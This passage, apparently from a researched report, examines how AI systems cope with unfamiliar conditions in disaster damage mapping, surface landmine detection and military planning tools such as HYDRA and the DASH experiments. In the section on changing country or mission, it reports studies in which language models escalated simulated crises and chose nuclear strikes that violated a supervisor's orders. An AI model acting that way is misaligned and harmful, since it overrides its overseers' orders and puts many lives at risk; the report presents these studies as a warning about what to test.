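Self-training also needs no local labels, and some versions don't need the old images either, which helps when licences forbid sharing those images or the connection is slow. The developer runs the old model on the new images, keeps the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and retrains the model on them as if they were correct labels. The retrained model then labels more images, and the cycle repeats.

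Results vary widely. On *BRIGHT*, one method of this kind lowered DeepLabV3+'s average by 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues had much more success with DCPL, which tries to correct systematic confusions in the model's own labels. They left three xBD disasters out of training, and also removed the other two tornadoes so that the Joplin tornado would be a new type of disaster for the model. DCPL raised F1 from 39 to 88 on the tornado, from 30 to 67 on a volcanic eruption and from 41 to 85 on a wildfire. Their task was easier than *BRIGHT*'s because it had daylight images, ready-made building outlines and only two damage grades. Even then, another method that used no local labels raised the volcano score from 30 to 76 but lowered the wildfire score from 41 to 24.

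Self-training fails when the model's confident predictions are wrong, because retraining on them reinforces the mistake. This is more likely when the share of damaged buildings changes. A model trained on disasters in which most buildings survived will tend to label doubtful ones undamaged, so after a severe fire many of the labels it generates for retraining will be wrong.

The winners of the 2026 contest tried to prevent this. Their system first classified the type of disaster. For a wildfire, which usually destroys the buildings it reaches, it lowered the threshold for "destroyed" and raised the one for "damaged". It also discarded labels that did not fit the type of disaster. Together with averaging over several models, these steps raised the score from 11.0 to 18.2. The system was the only ranked entry to exceed 10 points on the wildfire. Chen and colleagues do not separate the contribution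 of each step. The wildfire adjustment also assumes that most affected buildings are destroyed, so it would make the results worse for a fire that left most of them half burnt.

Without local labels, nobody can tell whether adaptation has worked. *BRIGHT* reports that the version of a model that did best on old disasters often did much worse on the new one than the best version for that disaster.

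### Training on a few local labels

Researchers can address both problems by using local labels to correct the model and to test it. The last column of the *BRIGHT* table gives the results when the researchers added one labelled image pair from the new event to the training data and used a second to choose among versions of the model. On average, this recovered about a third of the lost points. It recovered 60 percent for the Hawaii wildfire but only a tenth for Ukraine, where 513 image pairs cover six months of war and one pair is unlikely to be representative.

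To reduce the labelling further, Wang and colleagues developed PANDA, which needs only labelled examples of damaged buildings. An analyst can pick these out quickly. PANDA starts from a model trained on earlier disasters and gives similar features to buildings that probably belong to the same class. A second classifier learns from the labelled examples and gradually revises its predictions for the unlabelled buildings. The table shows F1 for the two Los Angeles fires, with the last row calculated from the formula above.

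| Method | Local labels | Eaton (14% damaged) | Palisades (65% damaged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | None | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Self-training (DCPL) | None | 62.5 | 71.8 |
| Supervised training | 25 damaged, 25 undamaged | 52.9 | 41.1 |
| Supervised training | 50 damaged, 50 undamaged | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| PANDA | 50 damaged | 93.3 | 83.5 |
| Every building marked as damaged | None | 25.0 | 78.8 |

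The old model labeled almost every building undamaged. Its overall accuracy was 86 percent for Eaton, where most buildings had survived, but 35 percent for Palisades. Correcting for the new base rate, as with the Patriot, would probably not have been enough, because the burnt houses also looked unlike those in the model's training data.

PANDA's result for Eaton is strong. For Palisades, its F1 score is only about five points higher than that of a baseline that marks every building as damaged, though its accuracy was 82 percent against the baseline's 65. With 400 labelled buildings, its F1 for Palisades rose to 92. DCPL did worse than the baseline on Palisades, and its score had a standard deviation of 17 points across three runs, so an agency that ran it once could have received a good map or a useless one.

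PANDA also depends on having the locations of buildings. When software had to draw the building outlines first, PANDA's F1 score on the volcanic eruption fell from 83 to 61, although its scores on the tornado and wildfire did not fall much.

### The first days of a relief operation

Gupta and colleagues write that responders need damage assessments within 24 to 48 hours. Waiting for a clear image can use up much of that time. The satellite images of the Los Angeles fires were taken on 14 January, a week after the fires began. Someone then has to align the images from before and after, and at this resolution an error of a few metres can be as wide as a house. The 2026 contest supplied already aligned images, and teams still had a week after receiving the new images to meet the final deadline.

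Labelling a small number of buildings fits the schedule. At an assumed 30 seconds each, 50 buildings take 25 minutes and 400 take a little over three hours. The roughly 4,700 buildings in each Mariupol training set would take one person 39 hours, so a team of ten could finish in half a day. Retraining probably adds hours rather than days for models of this size on a modern graphics card. Feature alignment and self-training need no new labels but still require retraining. A relief agency could therefore send out the old model's map on the first day, marked as provisional, and replace it on the second. Aid to a city at war often continues for months, which leaves time to label more local buildings.

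How analysts choose which buildings to label matters as much as how many they label. In Marash, where about 7 percent of buildings had visible damage, an analyst would have to examine about 670 randomly chosen buildings to find 50 damaged ones, which takes more than five hours. Choosing obvious ruins is much faster, but the model may then miss partly collapsed buildings, where survivors could still be trapped. A separate random sample of 100 buildings takes 50 minutes to label and gives the share of damaged buildings to within about 10 percentage points. Comparing this sample with the map would show if the model had marked nearly everything as undamaged, as the one in Los Angeles did.

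## Detecting landmines in a new country

Landmines can keep people off farmland and roads for decades after a war. Survey teams can look for surface mines with ordinary cameras on drones or robots, and a detector that worked in any country would spare each team from collecting its own training images. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors trained in Italy find mines in the United States.

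### Footage from two countries

The dataset has 33,771 images, with 12,433 boxes drawn around replica or inert mines of two types. The PFM-1, or "butterfly", is a plastic mine about the size of a phone that armed forces scatter from the air. The PMA-2, or "starfish", can have a tripwire. Most of the footage comes from *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Surface Landmines Using Optical Imaging* (Vivoli, Bertini and Capineri, 2024), which used an iPhone mounted on a demining robot. A college in Pennsylvania recorded the ten American videos.

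The Italian scenes show grass and gravel in sun, cloud and shadow. The American scenes introduce covariate shift. Long grass sometimes hides the mines, and the slopes, camera angles and distances differ. The butterfly mines are a different shade of green, and some of the starfish mines are blue.

A label shift also makes the American test easier in one respect. Mines appear in 27 percent of the Italian test images and 81 percent of the American ones, so the American set has far less empty ground on which a detector could raise false alarms. A real survey would cover much more empty ground.

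### Results for nine families of detector

Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 configurations from nine families of detector on the Italian images. The YOLO models process an image in a single fast pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. RT-DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE use transformers, the type of network used in large language models. The table gives each family's average mAP in points at an IoU threshold of 0.50 and the recall of its best configuration in the United States.

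| Family | Configurations | Italy | United States | Drop | Best US recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 5 | 87.6 | 42.9 | 44.6 | 42% |
| YOLO11 | 5 | 88.7 | 45.4 | 43.3 | 43% |
| YOLOv12 | 5 | 89.2 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 40% |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 88.4 | 36.5 | 51.9 | 37% |
| YOLO-Worldv2 | 4 | 89.0 | 47.1 | 41.9 | 39% |
| RT-DETR | 2 | 79.9 | 20.5 | 59.4 | 22% |
| D-FINE | 5 | 77.1 | 44.2 | 32.9 | 54% |
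| Faster R-CNN | 2 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 12.3 | 60% |
| RF-DETR | 2 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 16.4 | 68% |

YOLOv12-Small was the best single model in Italy, with an mAP of 90.8, but it scored 47.0 in the United States. RF-DETR-Large came first in the United States with 79.9 but had ranked 18th of 35 in Italy, so a team choosing by the Italian scores would have had no reason to pick it.

RF-DETR-Large had a recall of 0.675 on the American footage, so it missed 325 of every 1,000 labelled mine appearances. YOLOv12-Small missed 603. An appearance is one mine in one frame, and a camera usually films the same mine in many frames. Grass that hides a mine in one frame usually hides it in the next, so RF-DETR-Large probably misses a mine in five frames running much more often than the 0.4 percent of the time, or about that, expected if misses were independent. Lekhak and colleagues do not report how many mines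 each detector missed in every frame.

The recall also depends on the confidence threshold, which the researchers chose for each detector using Italian images. With a lower threshold, a detector would find more mines. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall a detector reaches, because precision cannot exceed 1. RF-DETR-Large's mAP of 79.9 therefore means it could find at least about 80 percent of appearances, averaged over the two types of mine, if the user accepted more false alarms.

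### Architecture, pretraining or training method

Choosing a model that transfers well is a form of domain generalisation. To choose well next time, a team needs to know why RF-DETR and Faster R-CNN transferred better than the other models.

Broad pretraining is one possible explanation. Nearly all the detectors had trained on COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, before training on mines. RF-DETR also contains DINOv2, a network trained on a much larger collection of unlabelled images. Such a network may already represent shapes in a way that still works when the grass or paint changes. Lekhak and colleagues say their comparison does not reflect differences in the scale of pretraining, but this is hard to accept for RF-DETR.

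Other results are evidence that pretraining isn't the whole explanation. YOLO-Worldv2 was trained on broader data than the other YOLO models but did only slightly better. The larger Faster R-CNN came second in the United States, with 74.6, although its pretraining was narrower than most. Its backbone was pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and its detection head started from random values.

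Architecture type does not explain the results either. RT-DETR and RF-DETR both use transformers, but one did worst and the other did very well. Larger models also did not consistently transfer better than smaller ones in the same family.

The training method may matter as much. All 26 YOLO, YOLO-Worldv2 and RT-DETR configurations used the same training software, optimiser and base learning rate, and none scored above 52.9 in the United States. They averaged 41.5, compared with 56.4 for the nine configurations trained in other ways. Large training steps could have caused catastrophic forgetting of general features learned in pretraining. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the others because the training method changed along with the architecture.

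Chance may also play a part, as each configuration was trained only once. In the radar experiment described earlier, random starting values alone made a very large difference to accuracy at an unfamiliar angle, so small differences in the mine results mean little. A better test would be to train each of three models several times: RF-DETR with DINOv2's pretrained weights, RF-DETR without them, and a YOLO model with its pretrained layers frozen.

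The most robust model, RF-DETR-Large, processes only 22 images a second on a data-centre graphics card, while YOLOv12-Small processes about 400. Lekhak and colleagues suggest using a fast detector to find candidates and a more robust one, or a person, to check them. This would reduce false alarms, but the second stage cannot recover a mine that the first one missed. With YOLOv12-Small as the first stage at its published threshold, the pair would find at most 397 of every 1,000 appearances. A survey team that can wait overnight for results would do better to run RF-DETR-Large on every image.

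### A labelling error that looked like distribution shift

SULAND_v2 is a corrected version of the dataset that Vivoli and colleagues released. In the original Italian labels, class 0 was the butterfly mine and class 1 was the starfish mine, but these numbers were swapped in the American labels. A detector that correctly recognised a butterfly mine in the American data was therefore marked wrong.

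Five YOLOv8 models trained on the original labels averaged 69.4 points in Italy and 10.1 in the United States. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the class numbers and scored the same predictions again, the U.S. average rose to 35.0. An error in the benchmark therefore caused about 25 of the 59 points of apparent shift.

The team also corrected many wrong boxes, adding 3,134 and removing 1,930 in the Italian training images alone. Models trained and tested on the fully corrected labels averaged 87.5 in Italy and 42.9 in the United States. That gap of 44.6 points is larger than the 34.4 left after correcting only the class numbers, because the better labels raised the Italian score more than the US score. Label errors can therefore make a real shift look smaller, as well as produce a gap that looks like a shift.

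Missing labels can also make a detector look safer than it is. Vivoli and colleagues reported that their system missed at most 1.6 percent of targets in familiar conditions. On the corrected Italian test set, YOLOv8 models of the same two sizes missed 18 to 21 percent. The thresholds and test procedures may differ, but missing labels could also explain part of the gap, because an evaluator can't count a missed mine that has no label.

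An evaluator can look for swapped classes by scoring the boxes without regard to class. If most boxes are in the right place but the model classifies nearly every butterfly mine as a starfish mine and vice versa, the labels are the first thing to check, because a change of scenery is unlikely to cause such a consistent swap.

### Tests on withheld flights

A landmine detector can perform worse on new images even when they come from the same country. In *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines* (2020), Baur, Steinberg and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN model on drone images of inert PFM-1 mines and their metal casings in New York state. When they split the images from seven flights at random into training and test sets, the model's mean average precision on the test images was 99.3 percent. When they trained it on six flights from 2019 and tested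 it on one from 2017, the figure was 71.5 percent. Later papers incorrectly call these figures accuracy. The 2017 flight was over rubble, which was also in the training set, so the model scored lower even on a familiar type of ground.

More varied data seem to have helped. In a second study, *How to Implement Drones and Machine Learning*, Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) more than tripled the training data and added images without mines. On a withheld rubble site, the new model had an F1 score of 0.86 for the mines and 0.98 for the casings. F1 and mean average precision are different measures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The rubble site also had the best result of several withheld sites, all apparently in the same state.

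A newer test at the same university, Binghamton, had a much worse result. Karwandyar, Pingel and colleagues (2026) trained YOLO models on images of PFM-1 mines and tested them on a separate collection that included 3D-printed replicas and an inert mine. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that recall fell from 93 to 24 percent for a model trained only on mines and from 85 to 14 percent for one also trained on COCO, so adding everyday photographs did not help. Precision rose from 57 to 74 percent for the first model and fell from 94 to 80 percent for the second. Such a detector could seem reliable to an operator, because most of its alerts are right and the mines it misses don't appear on the screen.

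### Breaching a minefield and returning land to civilians

Soldiers breaching a minefield must clear a lane for their vehicles quickly, often under fire. A false alarm delays them while they are in view of the enemy. A missed mine can destroy a vehicle and block the lane, but a commander may accept that risk because waiting can also get people killed.

After the war, the same ground may have to be safe for farmers and children. The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), published by the United Nations, set the framework for this humanitarian work. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), explains that IMAS define clearance as the removal or destruction of all explosive ordnance in a specified area, to a specified depth or other agreed limits, so a lane that let tanks through does not count as cleared on that basis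 alone.

Clearance is one part of a wider process called land release. Keeley, a clearance consultant, describes it as a way to determine where mines are not. It has up to three stages:

1. A non-technical survey gathers evidence about the area, for example from records and interviews, usually without entering the suspected ground.
2. A technical survey enters the area with detectors, machines or dogs to find where the mines are.
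3. Clearance teams search the ground that is still suspect and remove what they find.

Sri Lanka's standard (SLNMAC, 2024) requires "all reasonable effort" until there is "justifiable confidence" that no explosive ordnance remains. National authorities have to turn these phrases into measurable limits. IMAS's *Technical Note 07.11/03* tells them to set a minimum depth and a minimum target size. In Cambodia, CMAA's *CMAS 06* lets the depth depend on how people will use the land.

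Under the cost formula given earlier, the same detector needs different settings for different missions. If a miss during a breach is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alert at a confidence of 10 percent. If a miss is 999 times as bad because a family is about to farm the field, the threshold is 0.1 percent. These ratios are illustrative, and the thresholds are only right if the detector's confidence values are calibrated, which is doubtful in a new country. At such a low threshold, the detector may also flag many stones and leaves. Vivoli and colleagues consider a false alarm rate of about 30 percent tolerable for their robot because an operator can quickly check each alert on a screen, which would be harder under fire.

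The chance of finding every mine also depends on how many there are. If a detector finds each mine independently with probability r, it finds all n of them with probability rⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding them all, r must be about 99 percent in a lane with five mines and about 99.95 percent in a field with 100. No detector in the American test came close to either figure.

A camera cannot detect a buried mine, however good the model is. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (Baur, Lekhak and colleagues, 2026) compared nine kinds of sensor over a test minefield. Ordinary cameras found the largest share of visible objects on the surface, while geophysical sensors such as magnetometers were more useful for buried or metallic ones. Lekhak and colleagues therefore recommend their detectors for planning and inspection, but reject using them as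 the sole basis for declaring land safe.

That limited role could still save a lot of work. GICHD (2011) cites a study of 15 programmes that had physically cleared 292 square kilometres, of which only 2 percent was contaminated. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 plots each contain one visible mine and that a detector finds 67.5 percent of them. A team that starts with the flagged plots will reach 135 of the contaminated ones early. An alert is good evidence of danger, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of safety. If the team released the remaining plots without a further search, 65 mined plots would go back to their owners.

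Gasser (2024), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, asks whether readers would walk on land declared safe by a system that had passed only one or two trials. Establishing high recall takes far more trials than that. If a team places inert mines at n separate spots on local ground and the detector finds all of them, the team can be 95 percent confident that recall there is at least r when rⁿ is no more than 0.05. Showing 90 percent recall therefore takes 29 mines, 99 percent takes 299, and 99.95 percent takes almost 6,000. Repeated frames of the same mine count as one trial.

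A trial with 29 mines is practical, and large enough to reject a detector that works as badly as most of those in the American test. Printed replicas make such trials cheap, but Rock-Torcivia reports that the Binghamton model recognised replicas slightly better than inert mines. Some of the test objects should therefore be real mine bodies without explosives, weathered like the mines in the local fields.

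## Planning software in unfamiliar situations

A mine detector's job ends when it marks a mine, but a planning program also recommends what to do next. It can recognise everything correctly and still give bad advice if its goals, rules or expectations come from another mission. In simplified form, a planner looks for the action

a* = argmax_{a∈A} Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

Here s is the current situation, A is the set of permitted actions, P(s′ | s, a) is the predicted probability that action a leads to outcome s′, and U is the value of that outcome. New terrain or sensors affect the description of s. A new opponent changes P, new rules of engagement change A, and a new mission changes U. For example, a destroyed bridge may have a high value in a war but a low value in a relief operation on the same river, where food convoys need to cross it. This is close to concept shift, except that the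 best action changes instead of the correct label.

### The SAIL-ON programme

From 2019 to 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme on how AI systems handle sudden changes. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* lists surprise actions by an adversary, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain as conditions that AI systems handle badly. The programme funded agents (software that chooses a series of actions) meant to notice, describe and adjust to a change.

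Developers often test their own agents, so they know in advance what will change in the test. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DARPA therefore separated ten design teams from six evaluation teams, which kept the changes secret. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) note in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* that the agents also had to adjust while they worked, without going offline to retrain or waiting for many examples.

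The programme sorted changes, which it called novelties, into eight types. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by US Navy researchers, applies these types to a simulated mission called Scenario Zero. In it, an AI-controlled fighter jet has to destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers.

| Type | What changes | Example in Scenario Zero |
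|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | A civilian town or an embassy near the target |
| Agents | The number or abilities of other actors | Longer missile range; extra launchers |
| Actions | What another actor can do | A fixed launcher becomes mobile |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between several things | A launcher stands closer to a protected site |
| Interactions | How several things affect one another | A compromised sensor sends false data |
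| Rules | Limits that apply to everyone | No-fire zones; set hours for engagement |
| Goals | What other actors want | Launchers hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| Events | Changes that no actor in the scenario caused | An enemy fighter appears in mid-mission |

The boundaries between the categories are loose. Chadwick and colleagues count a no-fire zone as a change of rules, but in a later paper several of the same researchers count it as a change of relations. The final version of the list replaced "rules" with "environment", which also covers weather. The list is probably most useful as a checklist for evaluators, who might otherwise test many kinds of missile but leave out changes such as the presence of civilian towns.

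SAIL-ON tested changes in s, P and A, but not in U, the agent's own goal. Chadwick and colleagues say the goal should stay the same because changing it would defeat the purpose of the experiment. SAIL-ON therefore omits a change that matters a great deal when a force switches missions.

The scoring also depends on the mission. In Scenario Zero, an agent earns 1 point for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 for turning back safely and 0 for failing. If an embassy stands beside the target, turning back may be the best decision, but it still earns only half a point.

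### Testing an agent before and after a change

Each trial was a series of games or simulated battles. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a change and kept it for the rest of the series. They ran a conventional agent through the same series for comparison. One of the main scores was

NRP = P_agent,after / P_baseline,before

where P is performance, such as the share of games won. If the conventional agent won 60 percent of games before the change and the new agent won 45 percent after it, the score would be 0.75. For detection, the evaluators counted a trial as correct only if the agent reported a change after it happened and raised no false alarm beforehand.

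*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures in one evaluation using the board game Monopoly. The agent played trials of 100 games against three simple opponents and won 76 percent before any change to the game. The table shows its results after easy, medium and hard changes, in that order.

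| Kind of change | Games won | Trials with correct detection |
|---|---|---|
| Values, such as rents | 70%, 94%, 62% | 90%, 90%, 75% |
| New classes of object or action | 71%, 65%, 29% | 40%, 47%, 48% |
| Layout of the board or colour sets | 75%, 78%, 82% | 52%, 32%, 32% |

The agent looked one move ahead and estimated the value of each position with a formula based on rents, dice probabilities and similar quantities. When a rent changed, it could put the new number into the same formula. A new class of object may have no place in the formula, which probably explains why the agent won only 29 percent of games under the hard changes. An agent no better than its three opponents would win about 25 percent. A competing agent won 43 percent under the same changes, so the best agent overall was not the best for every kind of change.

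Detecting a change and performing well after it often did not go together. The agent noticed only a third of the harder layout changes but won more games than before. Holder and colleagues conclude from the whole programme that adapting well did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. Some agents were unaffected because their method did not rely on the detail that had changed. The radar experiment described earlier similarly produced many false alarms on images that the models classified correctly.

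Later agents improved. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that searches for small changes to its own program that would explain what it has just seen. In an outside evaluation and the team's own demonstrations, the planner regained its earlier performance and sometimes exceeded it. Holder and colleagues cite a study in which people were still better than AI agents at adapting to changes in a physics game.

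### An air strike in a military simulator

Monopoly has fixed turns and visible rules, so success there is weak evidence about war. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, moved an agent called HYDRA to a military simulator. Its aircraft had to destroy a target in each of 20 battles, with an unannounced change somewhere in the series. HYDRA adapts in four steps:

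1. It predicts how the battle will end and plans a route.
2. After the battle, it compares the prediction with the result. A lost aircraft adds 10 points to the difference, far more than a small error about the target's condition.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it tries changes to its model of the world, such as adding one grid square to the enemy's missile range.
4. It keeps the change that best explains the result, preferring the smallest if several do equally well, and plans the next battle with the revised model.

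| Change | Targets destroyed before | Targets destroyed after | Aircraft surviving after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near the target | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Longer enemy missile range | 78% | 9% | 64% |
| Target that survives more hits | 83% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather on the route | 100% | 71% | 100% |

An otherwise identical agent that could not revise its model destroyed no targets after any of these changes. The 5 percent in the first row is a good result because the right response was to abort. After that change, HYDRA hit the protected site in 5 percent of battles, while the other agent hit it every time. But HYDRA learned of the site from a news report after the strike, so in a real war people would have died before it could adapt.

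The 9 percent result is a real failure. HYDRA destroyed every target after the same kind of change in a simpler simulator with less randomness. Moving from the simple simulator to the realistic one was itself a distribution shift, and it hurt HYDRA's performance more than the longer missile range had in the simple one. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that HYDRA's model did not yet cover all the randomness of the realistic simulator.

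HYDRA could also reach the wrong explanation and still do well. When enemy jets appeared near a missile site, it sometimes concluded that the missiles had a longer range. It then stayed out of the area and avoided the jets by accident. The same mistake could be fatal if the jets moved.

The changes in the test may not have been entirely unexpected. Developers chose by hand which parts of the model HYDRA could revise: weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites, missile range and the number of hits an enemy could survive. These correspond closely to the changes in the test. HYDRA had no advance information about which change would come or when, but its developers had anticipated the kind of revision it would need to make. A force preparing for an unknown mission cannot count on developers having anticipated the revisions its software will need.

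### What broad training gives a language model

A hand-built planner can represent only what its designers included. A large language model has been trained on text about sieges, floods, ironclad warships, refugee camps and the law of war, so fewer situations are completely new to it. Holder and colleagues expect language models to help agents in novel situations by supplying knowledge in real time and supporting adaptive reasoning. The Maven Smart System already uses large language models.

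Broad coverage is not even coverage. A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text, so a war with a thousand books about it affects the parameters more than one with three. Let q be a planning question, c a type of conflict and a the advice. The model's answer then behaves roughly like a weighted average:

p(a | q) = Σ_c p(a | q, c) p(c | q)

Suppose 90 percent of the text in a language model's training data that resembles a question about supply convoys describes armies that control the air and usually drive by day. The other 10 percent describes armies under constant drone attack, which do not usually drive by day. If the question leaves out the drones, the model will probably recommend driving by day. Mentioning them gives the relevant 10 percent more influence on the answer, but a staff officer new to the theatre may not know that they matter. Later training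 on human feedback also changes how much influence each kind of text has, so its share of the data is only a rough guide to what the model will recommend. Much current doctrine is also secret, so older and more public wars are over-represented.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. DASH-2, the weapon-matching experiment mentioned earlier, took place in Las Vegas in mid-2025 and gave seven teams two weeks to build software. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), said that AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, which works out to about 400 times as many plans per minute for the AI.

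Nobody has published how many of the AI plans were usable overall. General Claude said some were not, and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for cloudy weather. The official account, U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true if the human staff also made many mistakes.

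Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, checking 300 plans would take five hours. If 30 percent were invalid, a hurried officer could choose one of 90 invalid plans. Generating many plans also doesn't guarantee a valid one, because they may all share the same error. Ten plans would almost certainly include a valid one if each had an independent 70 percent chance of being valid, but a program that ignores cloud cover may choose the same unsuitable weapon in all ten.

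The problems in DASH-3, held in September 2025, were broader and less familiar, ranging from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. Of the best tool's plans, 97 percent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the tools took less than a minute.

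The conditions of the experiment favoured the software, which weakens this as evidence that AI copes with unfamiliar missions better than people do. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), most participants had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, and the Air Force did not publish scores for the others. It also gave only one overall score, so the tool's advice may have been worse on the drifting ship than on the airstrike. The simulator did not fully model weather, and staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, so DASH-3 is little evidence that the tools had overcome the problem with clouds.

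### Changing the country or the mission

The Air Force has not said which DASH tools were language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two studies that tested language models directly in simulated crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not remove the risk. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are more useful as a warning about what to test than as a measure of current systems.

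A model's tendency to escalate in one crisis doesn't show how its advice changes between missions. Newer benchmarks cover more topics. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines legal risk, moral harm and regional bias, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes non-proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of a country by changing only its name and keeping the forces, geography and orders the same. Suppose a model recommends a strike in 20 of 100 runs for one country and 35 of 100 for another. If the name had no effect, a gap that large would arise less than 2 percent of the time. The evaluator should repeat the test in several wordings, since irrelevant details of a prompt's format can also change a language model's output. Even a consistent gap may not be bias, because a real country's name carries information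 about its allies and weapons. Using invented countries removes that information but makes the test less realistic.

To measure the effect of a change in mission, the evaluator would instead keep the country the same and change the orders, for example from defeating an armoured brigade to delivering food. The software's advice should change in response, so the score has to reflect whether it changed in the right way.

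### Documents, instructions and fine-tuning

A force can adapt a language model to a new mission by giving it documents, writing new instructions or training it further. Supplying documents is the quickest way to add facts. In DASH-3, people and software received the same roughly 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people forgot some of the material under pressure. The best tool's developers had standardised the data and converted the narrative passages into a form their software could use, so its score reflects their preparation as well as the model.

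Twenty pages fit into a single prompt, but a headquarters may have millions, so a retrieval program selects the relevant ones. It divides the documents into passages and converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers, called vectors. It then adds the passages with vectors most similar to the question's to the prompt. If a plan depends on five passages and the program has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, it finds all five only 77 percent of the time. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, so the model may still interpret a correct passage using patterns it learned from another war. Retrieval also cannot correct an outdated record, such as the one reported for the school in Minab.

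Instructions can state the new goal (U in the planning formula) and the new rules (A), and they take almost no effort to change when the mission does. But they don't supply missing facts, and the nuclear strikes in Xu and colleagues' tests show that a model may not obey them. A separate program can reject any plan that breaks a firm rule, such as a no-fire zone. This works only if the rule is written precisely and the database records the relevant locations correctly.

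Fine-tuning on doctrine changes the model itself, and can teach it abbreviations, the format of orders and the usual sequence of staff work. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the DASH series, warned of errors from language models that had not been trained on military jargon. Fine-tuning should reduce these errors, but doctrine describes the war that its authors expected. A model trained heavily on armoured warfare might use correct military language to propose destroying a bridge that relief convoys need. It may also lose some of the broader knowledge that made it useful in an unfamiliar situation. Separate LoRA adapters for each mission would limit the damage, provided someone selects the right one.

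The methods work best together, with instructions used for the goal, documents for current facts, and fine-tuning for language that changes slowly. The DASH results do not separate their effects. An evaluator could separate them by running the same model with and without the briefing, and with the raw and the standardised versions.

### Reliability and fit

Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, that armed forces are wrong to ask only whether a model is reliable. An officer can in principle check whether a vehicle in an image is a tank, but nobody can know beforehand whether a plan will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on bad reasoning. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries,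 such as an enemy's intentions, which do not.

For mysteries, Pfaff proposes judging how well people, software and procedures together fit their surroundings. Representational fit means the system presents the relevant facts clearly. Inferential fit means it produces plausible explanations suited to the context. Adaptive fit means it revises those explanations in response to feedback. Staff should assess all three in every decision cycle, looking for signs that their understanding no longer matches events.

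Much of the evidence supports looking beyond the model to the people and systems around it. The best DASH-3 tool scored as it did partly because people prepared its data, and the Patriot crews fired partly because their training discouraged doubt. At Minab, according to the Bloomberg report, an analyst had the right information but it did not reach the targeting database, a problem that a more accurate model would not have fixed.

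Other results show why model reliability still matters. Whether an infrared weapon can see through cloud has a definite answer, even in a plan for an uncertain battle. Engineers can test whether a model gets this wrong and correct it, as the possible rise from 70 to 90 percent in DASH-2 suggests. HYDRA destroyed only 9 percent of its targets mainly because its model of the simulator was faulty, and better teamwork would not have fixed that.

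Pfaff also cites an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. This depends on how much checking declines. If a tool is wrong with probability e and people catch a share c of its errors, the share of plans with an unnoticed error is e(1 − c). For example, if a tool is wrong 30 percent of the time and people catch 90 percent of its errors, 3 percent of plans have an unnoticed error. A tool that is wrong 3 percent of the time produces the same share if nobody checks it, and a smaller share if people still catch some errors. But if the error rate fell only to 10 percent and checking stopped, unnoticed errors would more than triple.

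The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on repeated feedback. Pfaff compares a military unit to a predator, which need not catch all its prey to survive. The comparison suits a search for supply trucks, where a bad guess wastes an hour, but not a strike near a school or a nuclear decision, where one error can be irreversible. Pfaff also gives no numerical measure of fit, so a commander could not easily tell whether the fit was declining.

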